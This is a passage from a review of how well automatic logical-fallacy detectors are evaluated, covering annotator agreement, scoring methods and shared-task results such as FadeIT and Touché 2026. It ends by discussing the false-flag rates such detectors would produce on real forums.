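The paper also states that 65 spans, or 28%, have alternative labels, but 65 out of 203 is 32%. The 65 is probably the number of extra labels, since 268 labels minus 203 spans is 65. At least one span seems to have three labels, so fewer than 65 spans would have alternatives. A share of 28% would be about 57 spans.

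The scoring works by comparing each predicted span with the spans in the key. A comparison scores 0 if the predicted label is not among the accepted ones. Otherwise the score is the length of the overlap divided by a length h:

- **Precision:** h is the length of the predicted span. Each prediction keeps its best score against any span in the key, and precision is the average over all predictions.
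- **Recall:** h is the length of the span in the key. Each span in the key keeps the best score that any prediction achieves on it, and recall is the average over these spans, leaving out those for which "no fallacy" is acceptable.

The paper illustrates the notation with a text of four sentences, a, b, c and d. The key contains two fallacies. One covers a and b together and can have label 1 or label 2, and the other covers d and must have label 3. A system makes five predictions, which score as follows if all four sentences are equally long:

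| Predicted span and label | Comparison with the key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a, label 1 | Lies wholly inside the first fallacy; label accepted | 1 |
| a, label 2 | Lies wholly inside the first fallacy; label accepted | 1 |
| b, label 3 | Overlaps the first fallacy, which does not accept label 3 | 0 |
| c, label 4 | Overlaps nothing | 0 |
| d, label 1 | Overlaps the second fallacy, which accepts only label 3 | 0 |

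Precision is 2/5 = 0.4. For recall, the system found one of the two sentences in the first fallacy, which scores 0.5, and nothing correct in the second, which scores 0. The average is 0.25, and F1 is about 0.31.

The scoring also has a weakness, because a system can gain precision by listing every plausible label for a span when several are acceptable. In the example, the system gave both accepted labels for sentence a and received full precision for each. If it had given only label 1, its precision would have been 1/4 = 0.25. Recall cannot rise in this way, because each span in the key counts only its best match.

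### How well people do on the test

Helwe and colleagues asked four volunteers to label 20 of the 200 texts under the same conditions as the models. The volunteers had degrees in engineering, data science or computing. Some needed up to four hours, and one wrote that they found the task difficult. One text argued that reasonable gun regulations do not lead to the government confiscating weapons. Each volunteer gave a different answer for it, and the answer key lists no fallacy.

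The paper's main results table sets the volunteers' scores on 20 texts beside the models' scores on all 200. The appendix has the models' scores on the same 20 texts, which allow a fairer comparison:

| F1 | Fallacy or not | 3 broad categories | 23 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four volunteers, 20 texts | 0.749 | 0.352 | 0.186 |
| GPT-3.5, same 20 texts | 0.338 | 0.095 | 0.034 |
| Best of the 13 models in each column, same 20 texts | 0.404 | 0.145 | 0.049 |
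| GPT-3.5, all 200 texts | 0.627 | 0.201 | 0.138 |

People score only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 in the main table, but on the same 20 texts they score more than twice as high at detection and over five times as high at naming the type. Those texts were evidently harder for the models than the rest. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap is not evidence of how current models compare with people.

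The volunteers' scores are low too. They could usually tell that something was wrong, but they rarely matched the answer key on both the place and the exact type of fallacy. Helwe and colleagues also used each volunteer's labels in turn as the answer key for the other three. The F1 on the 23 types then fell to between 0.093 and 0.144, and they concluded that their own key is better than any single person's. Part of their key's advantage may come from accepting alternative labels, which makes it easier to match.

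Twenty texts are too few for firm conclusions. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test. Groups of three crowd workers read 1,000 arguments, 200 from LOGIC and 800 versions that language models had rewritten in more emotional wording. The workers chose from five common fallacy types or "none". Kappa ranged across groups from 0.014, hardly better than guessing, to 0.591.

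Even on the 200 original quiz items, the workers' combined answers reached a macro F1 of only 0.563 against LOGIC's labels. Their scores on the emotional versions were about 14.5% lower on average, so alarming or cheerful wording seems to make fallacies harder to classify and to cause disagreement about labels.

### What low agreement means for a model's score

Suppose we score Ben's labels against Anna's, treating hers as correct. He finds 40 of her 55 fallacies and reports 10 that she didn't, so his precision is 0.80, his recall 0.73 and his F1 0.76. A model as good as Ben at identifying fallacies would score about the same. A model that scored 0.95 would have learned patterns in Anna's labels that Ben's don't follow, such as her personal habits or some feature of the texts that happens to correlate with her labels.

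The same kappa can correspond to different maximum scores. In the version where fallacies are rare, kappa is only slightly lower, at 0.44, but Ben's F1 is 0.50.

Most test sets use adjudicated labels, which individual annotators match better than they match each other. In the nine documents that Bonial and colleagues adjudicated, the two annotators' agreement on whether a sentence was fallacious had an alpha of 0.46, but their agreement with the final labels was 0.71 and 0.82. The two annotators had produced those labels themselves, so an outsider would probably agree with them less.

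The researchers then trained a language model on the nine documents. On two new documents, its alpha with the settled labels was 0.22 for detecting fallacies and −0.07, worse than chance, for naming the type. They suggest that a system cannot reliably learn distinctions that people apply inconsistently. But with so little training data, the model might have failed even with perfect labels.

A classifier may score higher than people without being better at judging arguments. MAFALDA's volunteers worked from definitions and had no chance to learn how the researchers resolved difficult cases. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled texts can learn the researchers' conventions.

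Annotator agreement on a fallacy type does not always predict how well classifiers do on it. Hasty generalization had the lowest kappa in the Reddit corpus and also the lowest F1, 19 out of 100, when Sahai and colleagues trained classifiers on their full data. But appeal to worse problems had the second-lowest F1, 35, even though its kappa of 0.59 was among the highest.

The way a dataset handles disagreement also changes the best possible score. A system can reach 1 on MAFALDA by giving any accepted answer for each fallacy. No system can reach 100 on FAINA, because its result is the average of its scores against two annotators who differ. Even a system that reproduced one annotator's labels perfectly would score below 100 against the other. Ramponi and colleagues do not report how one annotator would score against the other, which would be the natural comparison for AlBERTo's 33.3 on the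 hardest version of the task.

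## How are classifiers trained, and how well do they do on their own dataset?

Most published scores for fallacy classifiers are from in-distribution tests, where the training and test texts come from the same source. Nearly all of these classifiers start from a pretrained encoder, but researchers attach different components to it and feed it different inputs.

### One output per fallacy type

The standard design gives the encoder a separate output for each type in the label set. It works like this:

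1. The encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, h.
2. For each type t, an output layer turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability: pₜ = σ(wₜ · h + bₜ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).
3. During training, a program compares each probability with the label yₜ, which is 1 if the annotators marked that type and 0 if they did not, and calculates the loss: L = −Σ [yₜ ln pₜ + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − pₜ)].
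4. The program adjusts the output layers and the encoder slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over all the training texts several times.
5. Given a new text, the classifier reports every type whose probability exceeds a threshold. One baseline that Ramponi and Tonelli (2026) describe in *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026*, their overview of the FadeIT competition, uses 0.7.

If a post contains a slogan, a probability of 0.9 for "slogan" adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

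The loss also explains why such classifiers often ignore rare types. *TiGRO at FadeIT* (Atzeni, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of the 1,152 posts in FadeIT's training data contain circular reasoning. A model that gives every post a 0.9% probability of circular reasoning has an average loss of only 0.05 for that type, so learning to recognise it would reduce the loss very little. Loaded language occurs in 61% of the posts, and giving every post that probability leaves a loss of 0.67. Some teams therefore give errors on rare types extra weight in the loss.

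### Comparing an argument's skeleton with a template

An encoder trained in this way may rely on topic words, although many arguments are fallacious because of their form. In 2022, Jin and colleagues tried to get the model to focus on form. They started with a model trained to predict textual entailment. For each fallacy type, the model receives the text to classify as a premise and a sentence such as "This example is ad hominem" as a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

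Jin and colleagues changed both inputs. In the premise, they masked the content words:

- One program works out which words refer to the same person or thing.
- Another compares the remaining content words and links those with similar meanings, such as "Canada" and "Canadians".
- Neighbouring linked words merge into phrases, and each group of matching phrases receives one placeholder.

They replaced the name of the fallacy type in the hypothesis with its logical form, which they took from websites that explain fallacies. The table shows their example of a faulty generalization, with letters for the placeholders.

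| Original argument | Masked argument | Logical form of a faulty generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Jack is a good athlete. | A is a B. | A has attribute B. |
| Jack comes from Canada. | A comes from C. | A is a subset of C. |
| Therefore, all Canadians are good athletes. | Therefore, all C are B. | Therefore, all C have attribute B. |

Masking leaves function words in place, along with some verbs that hint at the fallacy. *Beyond Logical Forms* gives another example from the masked version of LOGIC, in which someone passes exams whenever they wear a certain necklace and concludes that the necklace is the cause. The masked text, "Every time A B, A C. Therefore, B causes A to C," still contains "every time" and "causes", which are enough to suggest a false cause.

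Jin and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together, using an encoder called Electra:

| Text | Description of the type | Micro F1 on LOGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name only (ordinary Electra) | 53.3 |
| Masked | Name only | 44.6 |
| Original | Logical form | 56.7 |
| Masked | Logical form | 58.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the logical forms, which give the model more information about a fallacy type than its name does. Masking alone lowers the score, but it adds two points when combined with the logical forms. The test set has only 300 examples, so that gain could be chance.

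The scores by type also suggest that the model still depended on wording. It did best on ad populum and ad hominem (79 each), which Jin and colleagues suggest are recognizable from numbers, words for majorities and insults. It did worst on deductive fallacy and intentional fallacy (26 each). Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the masking needs clear paraphrases within the text, which journalists seldom provide, and that each type has only one logical form, although people can commit a fallacy in several ways.

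*Beyond Logical Forms* addresses the shortage of logical forms by extracting three to six patterns per fallacy type from LOGIC, including both logical forms and typical phrasings. GPT-4o labelled 62.7% of the test examples correctly when given only the names of the types, 65.4% when given one logical form per type, and 73.2% when given the extracted patterns. Jin and colleagues' model had given the right label and no other for 47.7%, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

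### Adding the parts of an argument

Unlike LOGIC, the presidential debate dataset has human labels for claims, premises and the relations between them. For example, annotators labelled "We won the Cold War because we invested and we went forward" a false cause. The claim is that "we" won the war, and the investment is a premise offered in support. In 2022, Goffredo and colleagues used these argument labels to classify fallacies that annotators had already located. Their model reached an F1 of 84 out of 100 on the six fallacy types.

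In 2023, Goffredo and colleagues took on the harder task of finding fallacies as well as classifying them. Their model marks the spans by tagging each token. They added the argument labels in several ways. The simplest version keeps BERT's parameters fixed and extends its list of numbers for each token with zeros and ones, which record whether the token belongs to a claim or a premise and to a support or an attack relation. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, uses the longer list to choose the tag. Adding these labels raised macro F1 from 0.470 to 0.514.

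Fine-tuning the encoder mattered much more. The best ordinary fine-tuned model reached 0.724 without argument labels. Goffredo and colleagues' MultiFusion BERT, which combines the text with argument components, relations and parts of speech, reached 0.739.

That gain is small, and most of it depended on having all the extra features. With one kind of feature, MultiFusion BERT scored between 0.692 and 0.721, below the best ordinary model, and with two kinds it scored between 0.717 and 0.728. The scores of 0.724 and 0.739 are averages over only three runs each. Human annotators supplied the argument labels, so on a new debate another program would have to predict them, and it would make errors. The tests used only short extracts, so 0.739 is weak evidence of how well the model would do on whole debates.

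### FadeIT: Italian posts and 20 types

Contests allow a fairer comparison, because all the teams receive the same training data and the organisers withhold the test labels. FadeIT, held in February 2026, used posts from FAINA, 1,152 for training and 288 for testing. Seven teams submitted 25 sets of predictions. In one task, systems listed the fallacy types in each post, and in the other they also marked the spans of text where the fallacies occur.

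The organisers score every system against each of the two annotators and average the results. For example, one annotator labelled a post about an American study of a fast-spreading mutation with appeal to authority, evading the burden of proof, hasty generalization and vagueness, while the other chose appeal to authority, doubt and vagueness. A system that predicts the second list gets an F1 of 1 against the second annotator and 0.57 against the first (precision 2/3, recall 1/2), an average of 0.79. The official score applies the same method to all the posts together.

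| System | Approach | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiGRO, run 3 | Fine-tuned Italian encoder, 20 outputs for posts and 20 for spans | 56.4 | 33.4 |
| MALTO, run 2 | Fine-tuned Italian encoder | 54.6 | 32.6 |
| TiGRO, run 2 | Fine-tuned Italian encoder, 20 outputs for posts | 52.4 | 27.9 |
| UNICA, run 1 | OpenAI models prompted with similar examples | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Organisers' better baseline | Fine-tuned Italian encoder | 44.8 | 19.7 |

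Label counts published by two teams can be used to estimate how well a person would do. *Unica at FadeIT*, by Fenu and Atzori, lists how often each type occurs in the training posts, and its figures for the two annotators add up to 6,621 labels. Atzeni and colleagues counted a label once when both annotators gave it to the same post, and got 4,124. The annotators therefore agree on 2,497 labels, and one annotator's F1 against the other is 2 × 2,497 / 6,621, or 75. This is probably too high an estimate, since the two had discussed their differences before finalising the labels, but the best system is about 19 points behind it.

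### How the winning system works

The TiGRO system of Atzeni and colleagues has one encoder, AlBERTo, which was trained on Italian tweets, and 40 output layers, or decoders. For each of the 20 fallacy types, one decoder predicts whether a post contains the fallacy and another marks the spans where it occurs. Training updates the shared encoder using the errors of all 40 decoders, so learning to locate slogans could also help the system detect which posts contain them.

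Adding the 20 span decoders raised the test score for whole posts by four points. On the team's 231 development posts, however, the version without them scored slightly higher, 54.5 to 53.8. Adding post decoders to a system that marks spans barely changed its test score (39.3 without, 39.1 with). The case for using 40 decoders is therefore weaker than the ranking suggests.

The team also trained on every label that either annotator had given, and reports that this helped with every architecture it tried. The resulting system matched the second annotator better (58.7) than the first (54.1). Atzeni and colleagues suspect that the first annotator's labels are noisier. Another possible reason is that the second annotator gave slightly more labels per post (2.96 against 2.79), and a system trained on the combined labels tends to predict many.

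### Which types the systems can find

Scores differ greatly between types, which the average doesn't show. The table gives F1 on the test posts for the winner and for UNICA's prompted system. The last column gives one annotator's F1 against the other on the training posts, calculated like the 75 above.

| Type | Training posts containing it | TiGRO | UNICA | Annotator against annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
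| Appeal to emotion | 652 | 75 | 64 | 82 |
| Loaded language | 699 | 71 | 73 | 79 |
| Doubt | 214 | 67 | 49 | 83 |
| Name-calling | 362 | 65 | 36 | 80 |
| Slogan | 130 | 64 | 58 | 85 |
| Vagueness | 534 | 59 | 24 | 69 |
| Slippery slope | 84 | 25 | 48 | 76 |
| False analogy | 125 | 18 | 37 | 66 |
| Appeal to authority | 97 | 7 | 51 | 78 |
| Causal oversimplification | 68 | 5 | 30 | 74 |
| Straw man | 58 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
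| Circular reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

Frequency explains part of the pattern. Each annotator marked loaded language in about half of the posts, so a program that gave that label to every post would score about 67, only four points below TiGRO. But slogans and false analogies are about equally common, and TiGRO scored 64 on slogans and 18 on false analogies. Slogans are often hashtags, whereas false analogies and straw men have no such visible marker. For example, no single word reveals the distortion in one of Atzeni and colleagues' straw man examples, where the writer responds to a politician's proposal to distribute vaccines partly by regional GDP by asking whether the next idea will be to vaccinate white people and not black people.

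To test how well surface cues alone work, the team trained a much simpler classifier, a linear support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between posts with a label and posts without it. On the development posts, it came within about seven points of TiGRO on loaded language, appeal to emotion, doubt and vagueness, trailed by 15 on name-calling, and scored zero on the other 15 types. Its micro F1 was 47.4 to TiGRO's 53.8, so by that measure alone it looks almost as good as TiGRO, the later winner, despite finding only five types. Its macro F1 was only 15.0 to TiGRO's 32.7.

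Every fine-tuned system scored zero on circular reasoning. Only two runs scored above zero, both from teams that prompted smaller language models, and the better one scored 13. Those runs also predicted many fallacies that the annotators had not marked. One had a recall of 68% over all types but a precision of 28%.

UNICA's run came first on macro F1 because it did much better on rare types. The system, by Fenu and Atzori, first looks up the training posts most similar to the one being classified. It then gives GPT-5 a description of every fallacy, these posts with their labels and marked spans, and a list of features extracted by a separate prompt, such as whether the post makes an unsupported claim. GPT-5 returns fallacies with a confidence level, and the program discards those below 60%. Because the model has a description of each fallacy, it doesn't need hundreds of labelled examples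 to recognise an appeal to authority.

The team also had GPT-5.1 write 50 extra posts for each rare type. These posts can't be the main reason for the result, since UNICA also used them for its two fine-tuned language models, which had macro F1 scores of only 26.1 and 22.8.

The prompted system did worse than the fine-tuned one on common types, especially vagueness and name-calling, which count heavily towards micro F1. Whether a word is vague enough to mark depends largely on the annotators' habits. A fine-tuned model can learn these habits from over a thousand posts, while a prompted model has to infer them from a handful. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest studying how the two kinds of system could work together.

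UNICA's fine-tuned models scored far higher in development than on the test. Mixtral, the better of the two, fell from 64 to 47. The team had enlarged the training data by translating posts into Spanish or French and back. If it split the data only after that step, as the order of its description suggests, some development posts were near copies of training posts.

For spans, TiGRO scored highest when the exact type was required, reaching 42.1 by replacing AlBERTo with a larger multilingual encoder. The official ranking also gives half credit for the parent category, and another team, PuDy, won it with 50.9. PuDy trained on the broader categories as well as the exact types, and scored only 32.0 when the exact type was required.

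### MM-ArgFallacy2025: debates in text and sound

A speaker's voice, which transcripts leave out, might help classifiers recognise fallacies such as appeals to emotion. *Multimodal Fallacy Classification in Political Debates* (Mancini, Ruggeri and Torroni, 2024) introduced the first corpus for testing this, MM-USED-fallacy, and reported that adding audio improved classification. The corpus pairs sentences from the presidential debates with recordings. Copyright prevents the organisers from distributing most of the audio, so they provide a toolkit that assembles the dataset for each user.

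The corpus was the training data for a 2025 contest, which Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification*. The detection data has 18,925 sentences. The overview gives the size of the classification data as 1,228, 3,338 and 3,388 in different places, while Pittiglio, a participant, counted 1,278 sentences.

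For the test set, two annotators labelled the 2024 debates between Trump and Biden and between Trump and Harris. They agreed moderately on whether a sentence was fallacious (kappa 0.48) and on the type of fallacy (0.50). The set has 229 fallacious sentences, 142 of them appeals to emotion, and 1,946 non-fallacious ones. It contains only nine slogans and no slippery slopes.

| Input | Best macro F1 for naming the type | Best F1 for detection |
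|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.486 (team NUST) | 0.277 (organisers' baseline) |
| Audio | 0.356 (Pittiglio) | 0.210 (team Ambali_Yashovardhan) |
| Text and audio | 0.461 (team NUST) | 0.285 (organisers' baseline) |
| One fixed answer for every sentence | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The detection scores are low. A program that calls every sentence fallacious (last row) finds all 229 fallacies with a precision of 10.5%, which gives an F1 of 0.19, and the best audio system barely beats that. The detection score of 0.34 in the overview's abstract comes from validation data, which a team used while developing its system, not from the test.

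In classification, NUST combined the outputs of a text encoder and a speech model and passed them to a set of decision trees. The organisers credit its success to the extra examples of rare types that it generated with GPT-4. On text, however, it scored only 0.013 higher than a baseline that used an LSTM and fixed word vectors, an older technique than BERT. The test had nine slogans, so getting one more of them right could produce a difference of that size.

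Audio did not help overall. Nine systems, including the baselines, were run both on text alone and on text with audio. Seven did worse with audio, one scored the same, and one gained 0.008. Mancini and colleagues suggest one reason is that most teams processed text and audio separately and combined the results only at the end. Voices also differ between speakers, and memory limits forced some teams to cut the recordings short. Pittiglio cut them at 15 seconds, which shortened 17% of the samples and affected false causes and slippery slopes most, because they take longer to say.

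The labels may be a more basic obstacle to using audio. The annotators worked from the transcripts, so a fallacy that only the tone of voice reveals has no label, and a system that detected it would lose points. In Pittiglio's validation results, audio improved the score for only one type, slogan, from 0.67 to 0.71.

Pittiglio also tried giving the text model the preceding sentences of the debate. Validation macro F1 was 0.61 without them, 0.58 with three and 0.70 with four. This uneven pattern suggests that the validation set is too small to show how much context helps.

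His final text model averaged 0.72 over the six types in validation and 0.44 on the contest's test set, drawn from debates in a later election. He had split the training sentences at random, so sentences from the same debate could appear in both the training and validation sets, and 66 phrases occurred more than once in the data.

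## Can a system tell a fallacy from a sound argument that resembles it?

A useful detector doesn't flag sound arguments as fallacies, but most of the datasets can't test for this. Some contain only fallacies, and others have negative examples that nobody checked for every type of fallacy. Helwe and colleagues reused 71 texts already labeled "no fallacy". At least eight of them contained a fallacy by MAFALDA's standards, and a system that found those fallacies would have lost points under the old labels.

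Correctly labelled negatives can also be too easy. A program can correctly classify a comment that thanks a journalist for an article as non-fallacious without any grasp of reasoning. The hard negatives are sound arguments that look like fallacies.

### The same pattern, used well and badly

Douglas Walton, the philosopher whose definition of fallacy appeared earlier, catalogued more than sixty argumentation schemes, which are recurring patterns of everyday reasoning. The argument from expert opinion runs roughly like this:

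- E is an expert on subject S.
- E says that A is true, and A is about S.
- Therefore A is probably true.

Every scheme comes with critical questions for testing arguments of that pattern. For expert opinion, they include whether E is a genuine expert and whether A lies within E's field. Suppose two people argue that sea levels will keep rising. One cites a climatologist who measures them, and the other cites a talk-show host. Apart from the name and job title, their sentences could be identical. The first argument passes the tests, but the second fails them and is a fallacious appeal to authority.

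Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, use this idea to define a sound counterpart for each type of fallacy, which follows the same scheme but includes an answer to the critical question left unanswered in the fallacy. Five of CoCoLoFa's eight types clearly match schemes in Walton's catalogue, while false dilemma, appeal to nature and appeal to worse problems fit less closely.

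Some critics doubt that a clear line exists. Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy* argues that every named fallacy closely resembles legitimate reasoning, and that weak arguments shade into strong ones. Critical questions answer part of this objection because they concern the facts about the expert instead of the form of the argument. Some arguments still fall in between. A physicist who once worked on climate models is a better source than the talk-show host and a worse one than the climatologist, but an annotator would still have to put an argument that cites the physicist in one class or the other.

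### What the "no fallacy" class contains

Singh and colleagues had two annotators read 183 texts from the non-fallacious classes of four datasets. The annotators looked for sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of CoCoLoFa's eight fallacy types, and found three.

| Dataset | Texts read | Sound arguments with a fallacy's scheme | Texts that were not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 3% |
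| Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues | 30 | 1 | 40% |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 52% |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 65% |

The samples are too small to show exactly how rare such arguments are, and the annotators agreed less about this category than about the others. But if nearly every appeal to an expert in a dataset is fallacious, a classifier can flag all of them and still score well.

To test whether classifiers do this, Singh and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write two sound arguments on the same topic as each fallacious text. One used the same scheme as the text, and the other used a different scheme belonging to the eight types. A second model, DeepSeek, filtered out failures, which left 655 same-scheme and 738 different-scheme arguments based on CoCoLoFa.

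An encoder trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 16.6% of the dataset's own non-fallacious comments and 58.9% of the new same-scheme arguments. For an encoder trained on the Reddit corpus, the corresponding rates were 5.7% and 62.0%. Bad test items explain little of the increase. Three people read 72 of the same-scheme arguments and accepted 67 as sound, and the CoCoLoFa encoder still flagged 30 of the 53 accepted arguments that came from CoCoLoFa.

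When the new argument used a different scheme from the original comment, the encoder chose the fallacy matching the new scheme 85.9% of the time and the original comment's fallacy 0.4% of the time, so the shared topic hardly mattered. For example, if the original comment was a slippery slope and the new argument cited an expert, the encoder usually called the new argument an appeal to authority.

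Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises which scheme an argument uses but not whether the argument uses it correctly. That may be slightly too harsh. The encoder flagged 58.9% of the same-scheme arguments, whose critical questions DeepSeek had checked, and 93.5% of the different-scheme arguments, whose critical questions it had not. A classifier insensitive to the critical questions should have flagged the two groups about equally. Some of the difference arises because more of the different-scheme arguments were faulty (a separate panel accepted only 77.5% of a sample as sound), but that itself hints that the encoder responds to argument quality to some extent.

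Singh and colleagues acknowledge that generated text is a poor guide to how often a detector would err in practice, so they searched the datasets for real sound arguments of this kind and found 13. The encoder flagged seven of them as fallacious, compared with 21 of 110 other genuine arguments. The sample is tiny, but the texts in it were not written for the experiment.

A test by one of the same researchers had a similar result. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, collected 150 fallacious and 150 sound arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound ones contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore". A classifier trained only on CoCoLoFa flagged 96 of the 150 sound arguments as fallacious, including one that cited studies showing that exercise is good for the heart and concluded that the writer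 should go to the gym more often.

Singh then added 703 pairs of sound and fallacious arguments to the training data, and the false alarms fell to 40. Some of the pairs are easy to tell apart, though. In one, the sound argument is that somebody who hasn't eaten for 12 hours is probably hungry, and the fallacious one is that they must be a terrible guitar player.

### Touché 2026

The Touché competition on argumentation addressed this distinction in *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), which sets out three tasks: decide whether an argument is fallacious, name the type of a fallacious one, and sort a sound one by broad kind of scheme. All the arguments come from the Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues, which has eight fallacy types. The organisers chose sound arguments whose reasoning resembles one of these types and tagged each with that type. For example, a sound argument tagged "authority"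 is supposed to contain a legitimate appeal to an authority.

The pairing matches types of argument, not individual arguments, so a sound argument and a fallacy of paired types may be about different topics. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 115 fallacious and 118 sound arguments.

The organisers also supplied versions of the comments rewritten by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The "base" versions add whatever context the reader needs from the thread's title and the preceding comment. According to the guidelines that Touché (2026) gave participants, the "enhanced" versions also make the scheme clearly identifiable and, where the argument is fallacious, make the faulty pattern "more explicit and central". The rewriting therefore required the correct label for each comment, in the test set as well as in the training data.

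The organisers ranked the two versions separately. These are some of the macro F1 scores for detection that Touché (2026) published:

| System | Base text | Enhanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry on base text (llm-court-01, team grtsh) | 0.807 | – |
| Best entry on enhanced text (team seals-nlp) | – | 0.957 |
| Team uzhcl-for-the-win | 0.751 | 0.944 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder, team veritas | 0.737 | 0.927 |
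| Courtroom system from the organisers' research group | 0.704 | 0.841 |
| Word-count classifier, team sevitha | – | 0.884 |
| Organisers' language model baseline | 0.460 | 0.438 |

Because the two classes are almost the same size, random guessing would score about 0.5. The organisers' baseline scored lower because it labelled nearly everything a fallacy, including all but 13% of the sound arguments in enhanced text. The courtroom system, which has language models argue against each other about a text, scored much higher than the baseline but lower than several fine-tuned encoders.

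Every other system in the table that ran on both versions gained between 0.14 and 0.19 from the enhanced text. The word-count classifier matters most for interpreting these gains. It is a linear support vector machine, like the simple classifier that Atzeni and colleagues tried on Italian posts, and it uses only word frequencies, giving more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. It cannot follow an argument, yet on enhanced text it outscored every system that worked from base text.

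The same pattern holds for naming the type of fallacy. The best macro F1 was 0.859 on base text and 0.991 on enhanced text, where the word-count classifier reached 0.954.

### What the rewriting did to a complaint about Hondas

Touché's example entry shows where the extra points come from. In the base version, a Reddit user fed up with Hondas says that a friend's Civic died at 80,000 miles and that the transmission in the user's own CR-V failed twice. The user concludes that the whole brand is overrated, whatever the reliability charts may show. Labeling this a hasty generalization requires judging whether two cars are enough evidence about a brand.

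In the enhanced version, the writer says that two cars are "all the proof anyone needs", that "every single Honda ever made" is the same, and that personal experience "settles it once and for all". Few people who generalise hastily are this explicit. A word-count classifier can easily learn such phrases, because "every single" and "proof" turn up more often in one class.

The rewriting also changed the argument. The organisers summarise the base version as claiming that Honda is an unreliable and overrated brand, and the enhanced version as claiming that every Honda ever made is unreliable and nobody should buy one. Two broken cars are weak evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second, so the fallacy became worse as well as easier to see.

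The organisers say they provided enhanced text to make a difficult task more tractable, and they rank the two kinds of result separately. But nobody could produce enhanced text for a new comment without first knowing whether it was fallacious, so the 0.957 doesn't estimate how well a system would do on Reddit. The 0.807 is more relevant. Team helium, which entered the detection task only with base text, titled its paper *The Case for Naturalistic Evaluation of Fallacy Detection*, according to the Touché (2026) programme.

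Tidied text can also worsen the results of a classifier that hasn't trained on it. Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa encoder on Touché's 473 sound arguments. It wrongly flagged 24.6% of them as fallacious in the original wording, 26.2% in the base text and 36.6% in the enhanced text. Adding the context made little difference. Making the scheme more visible produced more false alarms, as one would expect from a classifier that reacts to schemes.

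Even the base text is probably an easier test than the organisers intended. The same encoder flagged 26.2% of Touché's sound arguments. That is closer to its rate on the Reddit corpus's ordinary negatives (16.3%) than to its rate on the same-scheme arguments that Singh and colleagues generated from that corpus (42.9%). When the encoder flagged one of Touché's sound arguments, its predicted fallacy type matched the organisers' tag only about 15% of the time.

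Touché's third task gives another reason for doubt. It labels arguments "external" if they rest on who says something and "internal" if they rest on the subject itself, and the organisers list authority and popular opinion as external. The eight tags are about equally common across the 473 sound arguments. If the same holds for the test set, around 30 of its 118 sound arguments should resemble an appeal to authority or popular opinion. The published scores imply that only five of them are labelled "external". Either those labels are unreliable or many of the arguments tagged as resembling an appeal to authority or popular opinion don't make one.

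### How many flags would be right

The best system on base text found 78.3% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 16.9% of the sound arguments. Of the arguments it flagged in the contest, 82% were fallacious, but that figure depends on half the test set being fallacies, a proportion no real forum is likely to match.

Suppose instead that 5% of the arguments on a forum are fallacious, and that the system makes errors at the same rates there. Out of 1,000 arguments, it would produce this result:

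| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Sound | 161 | 789 | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 39 of the 200 flags are right, or about one in five. In general, if π is the share of arguments that are fallacious, r the share of fallacies that the system finds and f the share of sound arguments that it flags, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

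The result depends heavily on the assumed 5%. If 20% of the arguments are fallacious, 54% of the flags are right, but if 1% are fallacious, fewer than 5% of the flags are. The true share of fallacious arguments depends on the forum and the definition of fallacy, and it varied widely between the kinds of source that Bonial and colleagues labelled.

The calculation may understate how often the system's flags would be right, because Touché's sound arguments were harder than average. The encoder that Singh and colleagues trained on the Reddit corpus flagged only 5.7% of that corpus's ordinary negatives. If the system had that false-alarm rate and still found 78.3% of fallacies, 42% of its flags on the 5% forum would be right. For nine flags in ten to be right, it could flag at most about one sound argument in 200, but the contest winner flagged one in six.

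Helwe and colleagues warn against using models to flag a text as fallacious without manual verification, and the results are consistent with that warning. The contest winner would be of some use as a first filter for a human moderator, who would read 200 of 1,000 arguments and see 39 of the 50 fallacies among them all. The moderator would also need to see the thread, and careful readers would disagree about some cases. Singh's annotators disagreed about "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist". One called it a false dichotomy because it ignores agnosticism, and the other accepted it as true by definition.

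Publishing the flags automatically, or hiding the flagged comments, is much harder to defend. On the 5% forum, four in five of the people affected would have argued soundly. If the system has the weakness Singh and colleagues found, its mistakes would also fall mostly on particular kinds of argument, such as citing a qualified expert or warning of a likely consequence.

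## How far do scores fall on a different kind of text?

The calculation for the 5% forum assumed that a detector would make errors there at the same rates as in the contest, where the training and test comments came from the same Reddit corpus. To check assumptions like this, researchers train a classifier on some datasets and test it on another. A low score on the new texts may only mean that those texts are hard, so it needs to be compared with the score the same model gets after training on texts from the new source.

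### Leaving a dataset out of training

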